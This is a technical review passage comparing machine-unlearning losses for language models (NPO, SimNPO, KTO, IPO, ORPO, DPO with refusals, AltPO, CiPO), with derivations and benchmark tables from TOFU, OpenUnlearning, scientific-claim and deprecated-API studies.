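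WMDP tests whether unlearning can remove dangerous knowledge. Fan and colleagues used its multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, which have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. They measured general knowledge with MMLU. No retrained model exists for this task. They also used RMU as a baseline, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the dangerous material.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
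| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65 | 59 |
| RMU | 32 | 57 |
| NPO | 26 | 44 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 48 |

Both NPO and SimNPO reduced the biosecurity score almost to chance. SimNPO scored four points higher than NPO on general knowledge but still lost eleven points, while RMU lost only two. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller drop to its changing just three layers, while the other methods changed the whole model. They acknowledge that both loss functions work by moving the model away from its earlier state, and that this does the most harm when the aim is to remove a capability. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports similar MMLU scores in its own tests, at 58.5% for the original model, 43.7% for NPO and 49.5% for SimNPO.

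Neither SimNPO nor NPO has a loss term that limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. *Unlearning That Lasts* attributes SimNPO's loss of utility to the missing reference model, because SimNPO has no such limit. But NPO's loss, which does use a reference model, rewards moving away from it on the forget set and doesn't cover other data. The reference model only determines how quickly that push weakens. Both methods depend on the retain loss to preserve the model's behavior on everything else.

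### Which change does the work

SimNPO changes two things at once, dropping the reference model and averaging over tokens. One could average and keep the reference. The loss would then be

−(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)])

and its weight would start at 1/|y| for every answer. Written in terms of p, this is SimNPO's loss with a separate margin for each answer, γ = −β log p_ref, where p_ref is the answer's p under the reference model. For an answer with p_ref = 0.99 and β = 2.5, the margin is 0.025, which is practically nothing. On TOFU, where 0.99 is the average over the forget set, length-normalised NPO would thus be almost the same method as SimNPO. SimNPO's lead in the main TOFU tests can hardly come from dropping the reference model. Length normalisation is a more likely cause, along with the different retain weights.

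Fan and colleagues' ablation supports this. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent, and SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's gradient divided by its length. Neither limit involves the reference model, so comparing them isolates the effect of length normalisation. With a retain loss added to both, the length-normalised version had much better forget quality on the 5% task. Fan and colleagues say this also explains SimNPO's lead over NPO. That explanation fits poorly with their paper's main criticism of NPO, which is about the reference model.

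The reference matters more when the model has learned some of the forget set poorly. An answer with p_ref = 0.15 would have a margin of 4.7, more than twice the largest γ in Fan and colleagues' search, where large margins were harmful. Training with such a margin would keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model had never learned. The second Markov-chain experiment comes closest to testing this. All its sequences had the same length, so normalisation could not favour one group over another, and SimNPO still unlearned the groups more evenly than NPO. But Fan and colleagues had chosen β separately for each method. SimNPO's β of 4, divided by 20 states, acts like 0.2 on a whole sequence, while NPO's was 1.0. A larger β makes the downward push on a sequence's probability fade sooner, so the difference in β could account for part of the result.

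Preference training offers more direct comparisons, with mixed results. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) compared DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO that keeps its reference model, and found that all three performed similarly at their best settings. The normalised DPO was less sensitive to those settings than ordinary DPO and gave shorter answers. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses such a loss, with β = 5, to stop differences in length from distorting the reward. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its version of DPO clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. These results may not carry over to forgetting, where the loss has no second answer to compare lengths with.

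*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses an unlearning loss closely related to length-normalised NPO. It applies NPO's loss to each token's log-ratio and averages the results, so it keeps the reference model and removes the advantage of long answers. Unlike SimNPO, it can give different weights to tokens within the same answer. The experiments with this loss test whether a technique called TRACE works with different unlearning objectives, so they don't show how the loss would compare with SimNPO on a forget set that the model has memorised unevenly.

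## KTO, IPO and ORPO applied to forgetting

Deleting the preferred answer's term turned DPO into NPO and SimPO into SimNPO. The same deletion turns KTO, IPO and ORPO into losses for forgetting a text. The resulting formulas are algebraic derivations, and only KTO's closely resembles a loss used in published TOFU tests.

### The losses without a preferred answer

In the formulas below, r is the log-ratio of the text to forget. It is zero when unlearning starts and becomes negative as the text's probability falls.

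KTO needs the least change because it already scores answers one at a time. For an undesirable answer, with λ_U = 1 and a reference point z₀ of zero, its loss is

L_KTO = σ(βr) = π^β/(π^β + π_ref^β)

A reference point of zero is realistic here. KTO estimates the reference point, z₀, from mismatched answers. On a forget set, these answers also lose probability during training, so the estimate would probably be negative, and KTO replaces negative estimates with zero.

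NPO's loss is −(2/β) log(1 − σ(βr)), and KTO's uses 1 − σ(βr) without the logarithm. In preference training, this makes KTO nearly ignore the answers that the policy gets badly wrong. In unlearning, those would be texts with a large positive r, which seldom occur. When r is negative, KTO's gradient weight shrinks more slowly than NPO's as r falls. With β = 0.1 and both weights rescaled to 1 at r = 0, KTO's weight is 0.79 at r = −10 and NPO's is 0.54. When r is very negative, KTO's weight is about twice NPO's.

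IPO's squared loss becomes

L_IPO = (r + 1/(2τ))²

This loss reaches its minimum when the text's log-probability has fallen by 1/(2τ). If it falls further, the gradient changes sign and training makes the text more likely again. As τ approaches zero, the target drop grows without limit, and training on the loss multiplied by τ approaches gradient ascent.

ORPO's supervised term disappears along with the preferred answer, though an ordinary retain loss can take its place. Deleting the preferred answer's log-odds from the penalty leaves

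L_ORPO = −log σ(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −log(1 − p)

This is the unlikelihood loss that inspired ORPO, applied to p, the per-token average over an answer, instead of to each token. The averaging is essential because the 10-token rejected answer from the first section has a total probability of about 0.0002. Without averaging, its loss would be almost zero before any forgetting.

The table shows how each weight changes as that answer's log-probability falls from −8.5, with β and τ both set to 0.1. Each weight is a multiple of its starting value, and a negative weight means training raises the answer's probability.

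| log π | NPO | KTO | IPO | ORPO penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −8.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −13.5 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.47 |
| −15 | 0.69 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| −38.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −5.0 | 0.03 |
| −60 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −9.3 | 0.003 |

In the first section's example, a retrained model gave this text a log-probability of −15. If τ were 0.077, IPO would stop lowering the text's log-probability at −15, while the other three losses would keep lowering it.

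### IPO's fixed fall

IPO's target applies to the whole answer, so it lowers each token's probability less in a long answer than in a short one. With τ = 0.1, IPO lowers the total log-probability by 5. This takes the per-token probability p from 0.9 to about 0.33 in a 5-token answer, but only to about 0.81 in a 50-token answer, which leaves most of the wording intact. Averaging the log-ratio over tokens, as some versions of Hugging Face's library do, would fix this, but τ would also need to change, because at τ = 0.1 p would drop to 0.006. At τ = 0.5, the target is a fall of 1 per token, and p drops from 0.9 to 0.33 at any length.

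Even then, every text's probability falls by the same factor per token, which would not happen with retraining. The probability of an answer the model never learned should hardly change, while that of a memorised answer may need to fall a long way. A developer would need the retrained model to set the right target for each text.

The reversal beyond the target would counter the kind of collapse that gradient ascent causes. At −60, the upward push is nine times as strong as the initial downward push. But some updates would then train the model on the text it is supposed to forget, which would be hard to explain to the person who asked for its deletion.

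### Where ORPO pushes hardest

The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), the odds. ORPO's weight on the average log-probability is therefore 9 at p = 0.9 and 0.43 at p = 0.3. With β = 2.5, SimNPO's weight is about 0.87 at p = 0.9 and 0.09 at p = 0.3.

These weights overstate how strongly ORPO acts on a well-memorised text, because each update changes such a text's probability only slightly. Multiplying each weight by 1 − p corrects for this and gives the size of the gradient with respect to the tokens' logits. The gradient ascent column assumes length normalisation, so that the columns are comparable.

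| p | Gradient ascent | SimNPO, β = 2.5 | ORPO penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

ORPO's push equals p, so it cannot exceed 1. It is strongest on text the model has memorized and weakest on text it has almost forgotten, the opposite of gradient ascent. That would suit a forget set that the model has learned unevenly, but it would also make the start of training rough. The average p on TOFU's forget set was 0.99 before unlearning, and at that value ORPO's push is about 100 times as strong as SimNPO's. A learning rate and retain weight tuned for SimNPO would therefore not carry over.

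### KTO on TOFU

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of NPO, KTO was one of the baselines that failed the 5% and 10% TOFU tasks, both with and without a retain loss. The scores appear only in plots.

The loss they used was a variant of KTO:

L = −(2/β) log σ(z − βr)

This version of KTO keeps the logarithm, so it is exactly NPO when z = 0. It was trained without desirable answers and used replies such as "I don't know" only to estimate z, which is β times the log-ratio averaged over those replies to the forget-set questions.

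The two losses therefore differ only in z, yet NPO passed the 5% task and KTO did not. The gradient weight may explain why. With z held constant, the variant's weight is 2σ(βr − z). Suppose β is 0.1 and a text's log-probability has fallen by 10, which gives NPO a weight of 0.54. If the refusals' log-probability has also fallen by 10, z is −1 and the variant's weight is back at 1, as in gradient ascent. If it has risen by 10, the weight is 0.24 and forgetting slows down. The first case seems more likely because nothing in the loss rewards refusals. The original KTO would set a negative z to zero, which would turn this variant into NPO, but the paper does not mention doing so. Its result is evidence against this variant but is little evidence about KTO's own saturating loss.

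### Refusals as the preferred answer

A forget set has no preferred answers, but a developer can supply them. For DPO, these are usually refusals such as "I don't know", which Yuan and colleagues pick at random from 100 wordings. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) groups DPO with refusals and NPO as replacements for gradient ascent that, unlike it, level off. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) points out that refusals suit only data in question-and-answer form. A page of a novel, for example, has no natural refusal.

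DPO with refusals failed the same two TOFU tasks as KTO. The loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce it by making the refusal more likely without making the true answer less likely. Suppose a 10-token refusal starts with a log-probability of −30 and training raises it to −0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 even if the true answer is exactly as likely as before. By then, the push to make that answer less likely is a tenth as strong as it was at the start.

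A model that refuses reliably may still have forgotten little, because a refusal only has to be more likely than the answer at the first token. If the first token of a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.001 and the other 49 each have 0.99, the model will almost never begin the answer, yet p, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is still 0.86. TOFU's forget quality compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers and does not measure refusals, which may be why DPO scored badly on it.

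On paper, the other objectives would behave differently with the same pairs. If the model has learned to give the refusal a p of 0.99, ORPO's penalty would fall to 0.1 once the true answer's p had dropped to 0.91. SimPO's loss, with β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, would fall to 0.1 only once the true answer's p had dropped to 0.23. *ORPO* presents its mild treatment of rejected answers as an advantage in preference training, but in unlearning it could leave a memorised answer nearly intact.

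Refusals also spread to questions the model should still answer. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained with DPO or ordinary fine-tuning on refusals answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. They consider this tolerable if the aim is only to prevent unwanted output, but not if it is to match a retrained model. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) warns that DPO may collapse into giving the substitute reply to every query, including those about retained data. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain losses, which train on retained answers or match the original model's predictions, were not enough to stop this. They add an answer preservation loss to protect the original answers.

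Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, measured over-refusal on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 260 questions about real public figures and chose half at random to forget. Direct training on refusals cut accuracy on the other half from 77.8% to 5.9%. A version that taught the model to reason inconclusively and then refuse cut it to zero. These runs used ordinary supervised training, so they show the effect of the refusals and not of DPO's loss. Because the split was by question, some retained questions may concern the same people as the forgotten ones, which would make over-refusal more likely.

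DPO's paired loss can work well when the preferred answer is not a refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test with two classes, the preferred label for each forget example was chosen at random. DPO with a retain loss came very close to the retrained model on the forget examples, and its drift on retained examples levelled off, as NPO's did. NPO still offered the better trade-off between forgetting and retention. Only supervised training on the same random labels failed to get close to the retrained model on the forget examples.

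### Invented alternatives

AltPO (alternate preference optimization) replaces the refusal with another answer to the same question. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes negative feedback, which makes a response less likely, from positive feedback, which makes one more likely. NPO gives only negative feedback on the forget set and relies on retained data for positive feedback. AltPO uses DPO's loss to give both kinds on each question in the forget set, so the model also learns what to say instead.

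Giving each question its own false answer should help with both problems that refusals cause. The model would have no single reply to repeat everywhere. A false answer can also share its opening and sentence structure with the true one and differ only in the facts, so changing the first token would do little to separate the two, and training would have to act on the words that carry the information.

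*Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes sample answers from TOFU's 10% task in which the AltPO model gives wrong answers instead of refusing. Asked which award the invented author Rohani had won, it named the Hugo Award instead of the Nebula Award. The answer was fluent, whereas NPO's model repeated the word "nor", but it still linked him to science fiction. The AltPO model also gave wrong answers about authors it was supposed to remember. It named Luis Marcelo Garcia instead of Jaime Vasquez as a crime writer from Santiago, and made up a title for another author's latest book.

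Qin and colleagues chose these examples to promote their own method, DiPO, which works on the probabilities of individual tokens and needs no alternative answers. One of their criticisms of AltPO is also doubtful. They count it as a leak that the model still said an author usually writes in English, but a model that had never read about her might well guess the same. On the 10% task, they report a forget quality of 0.86 for DiPO and 0.45 for the best baseline. AltPO is one of the baselines, so it presumably scored no higher.

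Refusals and false answers each carry a risk for the person who asked for the deletion. Li and colleagues argue that consistent refusals reveal to outsiders which data someone has asked to have deleted. Yuan and colleagues warn that people may believe and repeat plausible false answers, and that person may then have to reveal the truth to correct them. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the two options by training models with DPO, using either refusals or invented passages as the preferred answers. In both versions, the prompt asks the model to describe the subject to be forgotten, and the original model's description is the rejected answer, so the pairs can be made without the original training text.

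### SimPO with pairs

CiPO (counterfactual unlearning through iterative preference optimization) applies SimPO to pairs of answers, one false and one true. Li and colleagues designed it for reasoning models, which can reveal a fact in their reasoning steps even when the final answer omits it.

The model first writes a false answer to each forget-set question, then a chain of reasoning that leads to it. Brief supervised training on these texts follows. In each later round, the current model answers the forget-set questions again, and its new answers become the rejected responses in the preference pairs. The loss combines SimPO on these pairs, a supervised term on the false answers and a retain loss. Li and colleagues chose SimPO because it needs no reference model, which might still contain the association to be forgotten, and because its length normalisation suits long chains of reasoning.

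Sampling new answers from the model solves a problem with fixed pairs. Once the model ranks a fixed pair correctly by a wide enough margin, SimPO's gradient becomes small, even if the model can still reveal the fact in other words. A new sample brings that wording into the training pair. If the model has instead adopted the false answer, the sample is nearly identical to the false answer it is paired with, so their gradients almost cancel and the update is small.

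The main test of removing data about real people used the same 260 questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A language model judged the answers and scored how much the reasoning revealed. R²MU is a version of RMU that also disrupts the model's internal representations of its reasoning.

| Training | Forgotten questions answered correctly (%) | Leakage in reasoning | Retained questions answered correctly (%) |
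| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 80.0 | 0.79 | 79.1 |
| NPO | 37.2 | No reasoning left | 23.0 |
| Refusal, final answer only | 5.4 | 0.64 | 10.4 |
| Refusal after inconclusive reasoning | 55.0 | 0.53 | 49.6 |
| R²MU | 34.9 | 0.45 | 70.4 |
| CiPO | 31.8 | 0.44 | 81.5 |

CiPO kept all of the model's accuracy on retained questions. The model still correctly answered almost a third of the questions it was meant to forget, although the paper's abstract refers to "completely removing knowledge" from reasoning and answers. Training the model to refuse only in its final answer reduced correct answers to 5%, but its reasoning still revealed most of what it had revealed before, so such training may remove little knowledge.

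Li and colleagues also tested CiPO on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning added. On its 10% task, CiPO raised the forgetting score from 0.14 to 0.55 for answers and from 0.05 to 0.45 for reasoning, while accuracy on GSM8K's math problems fell only from 61.7% to 58.8%. R²MU forgot more of the reasoning (0.57) but had lower utility. NPO and all the refusal methods scored zero on GSM8K.

Those zeros should be interpreted with some caution. The benchmark's starting model had collapsed before any unlearning. It scored zero on GSM8K and 23.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so Li and colleagues trained a replacement. After NPO, their replacement scored the same 23.6% on MMLU and had a similar perplexity on Wikipedia text (612, against 603 for the collapsed model). Training settings that damage this kind of model could explain part of CiPO's lead.

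An ablation on the 1% task gives better evidence about SimPO's part in the method. Removing SimPO reduced forgetting more than removing any other component, and the supervised stage alone produced almost none. The model therefore has to learn to reject true answers as well as train on false ones. Using fixed answers instead of fresh ones also greatly reduced forgetting. But Li and colleagues did not replace SimPO with DPO or another preference loss, so the experiment does not show that dropping the reference model helped.

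### ORPO and IPO

No published work appears to test ORPO or IPO as a loss for removing text from a language model. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers only DPO with refusals and NPO under preference optimisation. It rates that family high for preserving utility and medium for robust forgetting, but those ratings can't be assumed to hold for objectives it did not include.

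CiPO comes closest to a test of ORPO because, like ORPO, it adds a supervised term on the preferred answer to a length-normalised, reference-free preference loss. In the ablation, removing that term lowered both utility and forgetting in answers. In ordinary preference training, however, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO's results improved when they moved the supervised term to a separate stage. The term may be more useful in unlearning because the preferred answers are false statements that the model had no earlier reason to produce. CiPO's results are still no substitute for testing ORPO's penalty, because SimPO and ORPO treat memorised text very differently.

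IPO would be easy to test on TOFU because the retrained model shows how far each forgotten answer's log-probability should fall. Researchers could check whether any single value of τ gives roughly the right drop for most answers.

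## SimNPO in independent benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, and SimNPO ranked first. The paper's library, also called OpenUnlearning, runs every method and measure with the same code. SimNPO's developers took no part in the comparison, and Dorna and Mekala had earlier proposed AltPO, which SimNPO beat. But SimNPO led by only 0.01, and that lead depends on how the benchmark combines its scores.

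### How OpenUnlearning ranked the methods

The comparison used Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's 10% task. Each model received three scores between 0 and 1:

- Memorisation combines four measures of how well the model still knows the forgotten answers. Dorna and colleagues invert them, so a higher score means more forgetting.
- Privacy measures how closely the model matches the retrained model under four membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data.
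- Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's verdict on whether answers about the forgotten authors are gibberish.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. In the table, UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget, and gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent.

| Model | Overall | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall without privacy |
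| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
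| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

(For the retrained model without privacy, the paper repeats 0.58, but its memorisation and utility scores give 0.47.)

NPO scored higher than SimNPO on forgetting and almost the same on utility. NPO ranks far lower because its privacy score of 0.06 lowers the harmonic mean. Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops to sixth. Leaving out utility instead would put RMU first, with 0.48 to SimNPO's 0.42. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that different ranking schemes produce very different orders and do not claim to have found the right scheme.

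If the goal is to match the retrained model, the ranking without privacy is the worse of the two. The retrained model itself would come seventh out of nine in that ranking, because it still gives partly correct answers and so gets a low memorisation score. A method can therefore rank above the retrained model by forgetting too much.

Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trial runs per method and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left privacy out because measuring it requires a retrained model. This rule rewarded further forgetting even past the retrained model's level, so if NPO had a milder run that matched the retrained model more closely, it may not have been selected. SimNPO's chosen run had a memorisation score of 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model's, presumably because none of its trial settings produced more forgetting without losing utility.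 Its first place therefore depends partly on which settings the search included.

Chance also affects such rankings. *Temper-Then-Tilt* repeated TOFU tests with five random seeds on Llama 3.1 8B. On one task, SimNPO's forget quality ranged from 0.003, a clear failure, to 0.967, while NPO's ranged from 0.065 to 0.367. SimNPO had the higher average but lost to NPO on one seed. Its lead in model utility was much steadier, with scores of 0.64 to 0.67 against NPO's 0.49 to 0.51. On another task, NPO had a slightly higher average forget quality (0.79 against 0.75).

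### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 measures of forgetting on models whose training history they knew. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, presented as the original questions, as paraphrases or as biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, some on the retained authors alone and others also on wrong answers or celebrity biographies. This variety makes it harder for a measure to succeed by detecting TOFU's style instead of its facts.

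A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen model without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the measure separates the two groups perfectly.

Dorna and colleagues scored each measure's robustness with two further tests on about 400 unlearned models, after filtering out those with badly damaged utility or too little forgetting. The first test compresses a model's weights to 4 bits. This cannot add knowledge, so if a measure detects more knowledge afterwards, it probably missed some before. The second test trains the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set for one pass. If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the measure gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, because the unlearned model apparently retained knowledge that the measure had missed.

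| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
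| Membership attack using the model's loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best. It measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest correctly. Exact memorisation, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the preceding tokens of the true answer, came second. There was no pass mark, but only these two measures had an overall score of at least 0.8.

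The 12 measures did not include forget quality, the score used for most of the TOFU results for NPO and SimNPO. Forget quality is calculated from the truth ratio, which separated the two groups of models best but did poorly on relearning. A good forget quality score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model's preferences between right and wrong answers have changed, but weak evidence that it has lost the underlying knowledge.

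ROUGE would rank a model that has the knowledge below one that lacks it about a fifth of the time. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so a model can match much of the wording without knowing the fact. MUSE's answers are short, so word overlap should be more informative there, and its ROUGE scores may be more reliable than this test suggests.

These results also weaken the case for SimNPO's first place. The privacy score that puts it ahead of NPO is based entirely on four membership attacks, three of which had the lowest overall scores of all 12 measures. However, the test used only one small model and one TOFU task, and Dorna and colleagues say it needs to be extended to other settings.

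### Scientific claims

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested whether unlearning could remove scientific findings that a model had learned during its original training. Its SciUnlearn benchmark draws on computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. The paper reports SimNPO results only for the computer science part, which has 170 claims from 76 papers.

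A language model wrote several questions about each claim, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. The questions were divided into two sets covering the same claims. If unlearning on one set removes a claim, the unlearned model should also fail the other set's questions about that claim. The table gives exact-match accuracy after training all the parameters of OLMo 3 7B Instruct on the first set. "Related papers" are retained questions about work that the target papers cite.

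| Method | First set (%) | Second set (%) | Related papers (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 94.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference | 55.6 | 87.1 | 93.0 | 56.2 |
| NPO | 89.6 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 57.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 74.8 | 90.1 | 83.2 | 57.7 |
| SimNPO | 91.2 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 58.2 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 64.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 59.0 |

With a retain loss, SimNPO made models forget more than NPO did and damaged related knowledge less, but gradient difference made them forget even more. The study did not include DPO or gradient ascent without a retain loss.

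Forgetting did not carry over to the second set with any method. SimNPO with a retain loss cut accuracy on the first set by almost 30 points but did not change accuracy on the second. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress surface patterns instead of removing claims.

Even the forgetting on the first set may be shallower than it looks. Paul and colleagues also trained OLMo with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights instead of all the parameters. After LoRA training on the first set with SimNPO and a retain loss, the model answered 38 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, but none of the 101 in the second set. In the published examples, the two versions of a true-or-false question have opposite answers. If the first set contained mostly true statements and the second mostly false ones, the model could produce these results just by avoiding the word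 "True".

The order of the methods also changes with the training set-up. Paul and colleagues also ran the LoRA tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct. With the full training of OLMo and both question sets included, there are six comparisons between methods with a retain loss. SimNPO forgot more than NPO in four of them and less in two. Gradient difference forgot more than SimNPO in five. In the sixth, SimNPO forgot more by exact match (46.1% against 53.9% for gradient difference), but gradient difference forgot more by ROUGE (61.6 against 65.9 for SimNPO).

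Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. When all of OLMo's parameters were trained on the second set, NPO and SimNPO without a retain loss had identical results in ten of eleven columns, which suggests a copying error.

### Deprecated programming interfaces

Code models often suggest functions that a software library has since replaced. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to make models stop using such deprecated functions, such as PyTorch's torch.norm, now replaced by torch.linalg.norm. They started with 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and collected real code in which a model might use them. For each of three models, they kept a piece of code only if the model used the old function in at least one of five attempts to complete it.

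The table averages results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, StarCoder2 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, all trained with LoRA. The first two columns give the shares of completions containing the old and new functions, respectively. The third gives the share of unrelated completions that still use the same function as before unlearning. HumanEval tests general programming ability.

| Method | Old function (%) | New function (%) | Unrelated code unchanged (%) | HumanEval (%) |
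| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30.7 | 16.4 | – | 47.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.0 | 11.6 | 65.1 | 42.9 |
| Gradient difference | 3.8 | 23.3 | 85.6 | 46.8 |
| DPO with refusals | 11.4 | 22.3 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| NPO | 14.1 | 23.0 | 93.1 | 48.2 |
| SimNPO | 3.8 | 7.3 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

SimNPO suppressed the old functions far better than NPO or DPO, but it did more damage than NPO, DPO or gradient ascent. It also made the models less likely to use the replacement functions. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of completions containing the replacement fell from 19.6% to 0.8%. Old and new names often share most of their tokens, so lowering the probability of one can easily lower the other's. Liu and colleagues judged gradient difference the best compromise.

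Unlike in the claims study, forgetting carried over to new prompts. SimNPO's models used the deprecated functions in only 3.7% of completions for code left out of the unlearning data. Lowering the probability of particular strings would produce both results, because a deprecated function has the same name everywhere, while a scientific claim can require a different answer each time someone asks about it.

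Gradient difference did well in the two 2026 studies but came last in OpenUnlearning, partly because neither 2026 study compares its models with a retrained one, so excessive forgetting doesn't lower a method's score. Its retained examples in the code study were also unusually helpful, because they were the models' own completions of the same prompts without the deprecated function. They gave each model examples of what it could write instead.

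### How the settings can reverse a ranking

Paul and colleagues describe SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective and treat adding a retain loss as an extension. Fan and colleagues used SimNPO with a retain loss in their main tests, and OpenUnlearning's formula also includes one, so the row labelled "SimNPO with retain loss" in the claims study is the one to compare with the earlier results. Without a retain loss, full training barely affected accuracy on the first question set, while LoRA training lowered it to 75.4% and reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.8% to 43.7%.

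Liu and colleagues describe SimNPO as using only the text to be forgotten. They mention retained examples only for gradient difference and a method that penalises KL divergence. When they compare SimNPO with gradient difference, they are therefore also comparing training without retained data to training with it.

The choice of β matters as much. Both 2026 studies used the same β for NPO and SimNPO, 0.3 in the claims study and 1 in the code study. Equal values do not make the methods comparable, because β multiplies the whole answer's log-ratio in NPO but the average log-probability per token in SimNPO. The table shows how much of each method's initial gradient weight remains after unlearning lowers the per-token probability p of a 10-token text from 0.9 to 0.5, with a SimNPO margin γ of zero.

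| Settings | NPO weight remaining | SimNPO weight remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical for TOFU: β = 0.1 for NPO, 2.5 for SimNPO | 71% | 35% |
| Claims study: β = 0.3 for both | 29% | 91% |
| Code study: β = 1 for both | 0.6% | 70% |

With typical TOFU settings, SimNPO's updates weaken sooner than NPO's. With the settings in the 2026 studies, NPO's weaken much sooner, and SimNPO behaves more like gradient ascent. This fits the results on code, where NPO forgot the least of the methods in the table and SimNPO did the kind of damage expected from gradient ascent. By contrast, OpenUnlearning tried only β values of 3.5 and 4.5 for SimNPO, which would leave 20% and 11% of its gradient weight. That may be why its SimNPO model stopped so close to the retrained one.

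The learning rate and length of training also differed. In the claims study, SimNPO's learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice NPO's. For the first question set, SimNPO trained for 30 passes with a retain loss and 15 without, so the retain loss was not the only reason the version with it forgot more. The questions are also a poor test of length normalisation, SimNPO's most distinctive feature, because nearly half are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and dividing the log-probability of a one-token answer such as "A" or "True" by its length changes nothing.

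Even the names of the constants vary. OpenUnlearning calls SimNPO's margin δ instead of γ, and its list of trial settings includes δ twice, once with 0 and 1 and once with 0.125 and 0.25. One of these is presumably a different constant, and the list gives 24 combinations instead of the stated 27. For SimNPO, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tried δ from 0.125 to 0.25 and β from 2.0 to 4.5. In *EvoMU* (2026), d switches the retain loss on or off and γ is the weight of that loss. Copying a setting by name from one paper to another could therefore change the method.

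*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses a fairer procedure. Within each benchmark, every method gets the same model, data and training length, and its own search over learning rates and any other constants it has. The paper reports the best trade-offs across all settings instead of one selected run. In one set of tests, each method gets nine runs, which for SimNPO combine three learning rates with three values of β. Such a small search can still miss a method's best settings, but NPO and SimNPO no longer have to share one value of β.

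## Whether the forgotten material can be recovered

NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of particular answers to particular prompts. This might remove what the model learned from the forget set, or only stop the model from producing it. Asking plain questions cannot distinguish the two, so researchers have tried to recover the material by fine-tuning unlearned models again, storing their weights at lower precision, and prompting them adversarially.

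### How knowledge can survive a low probability

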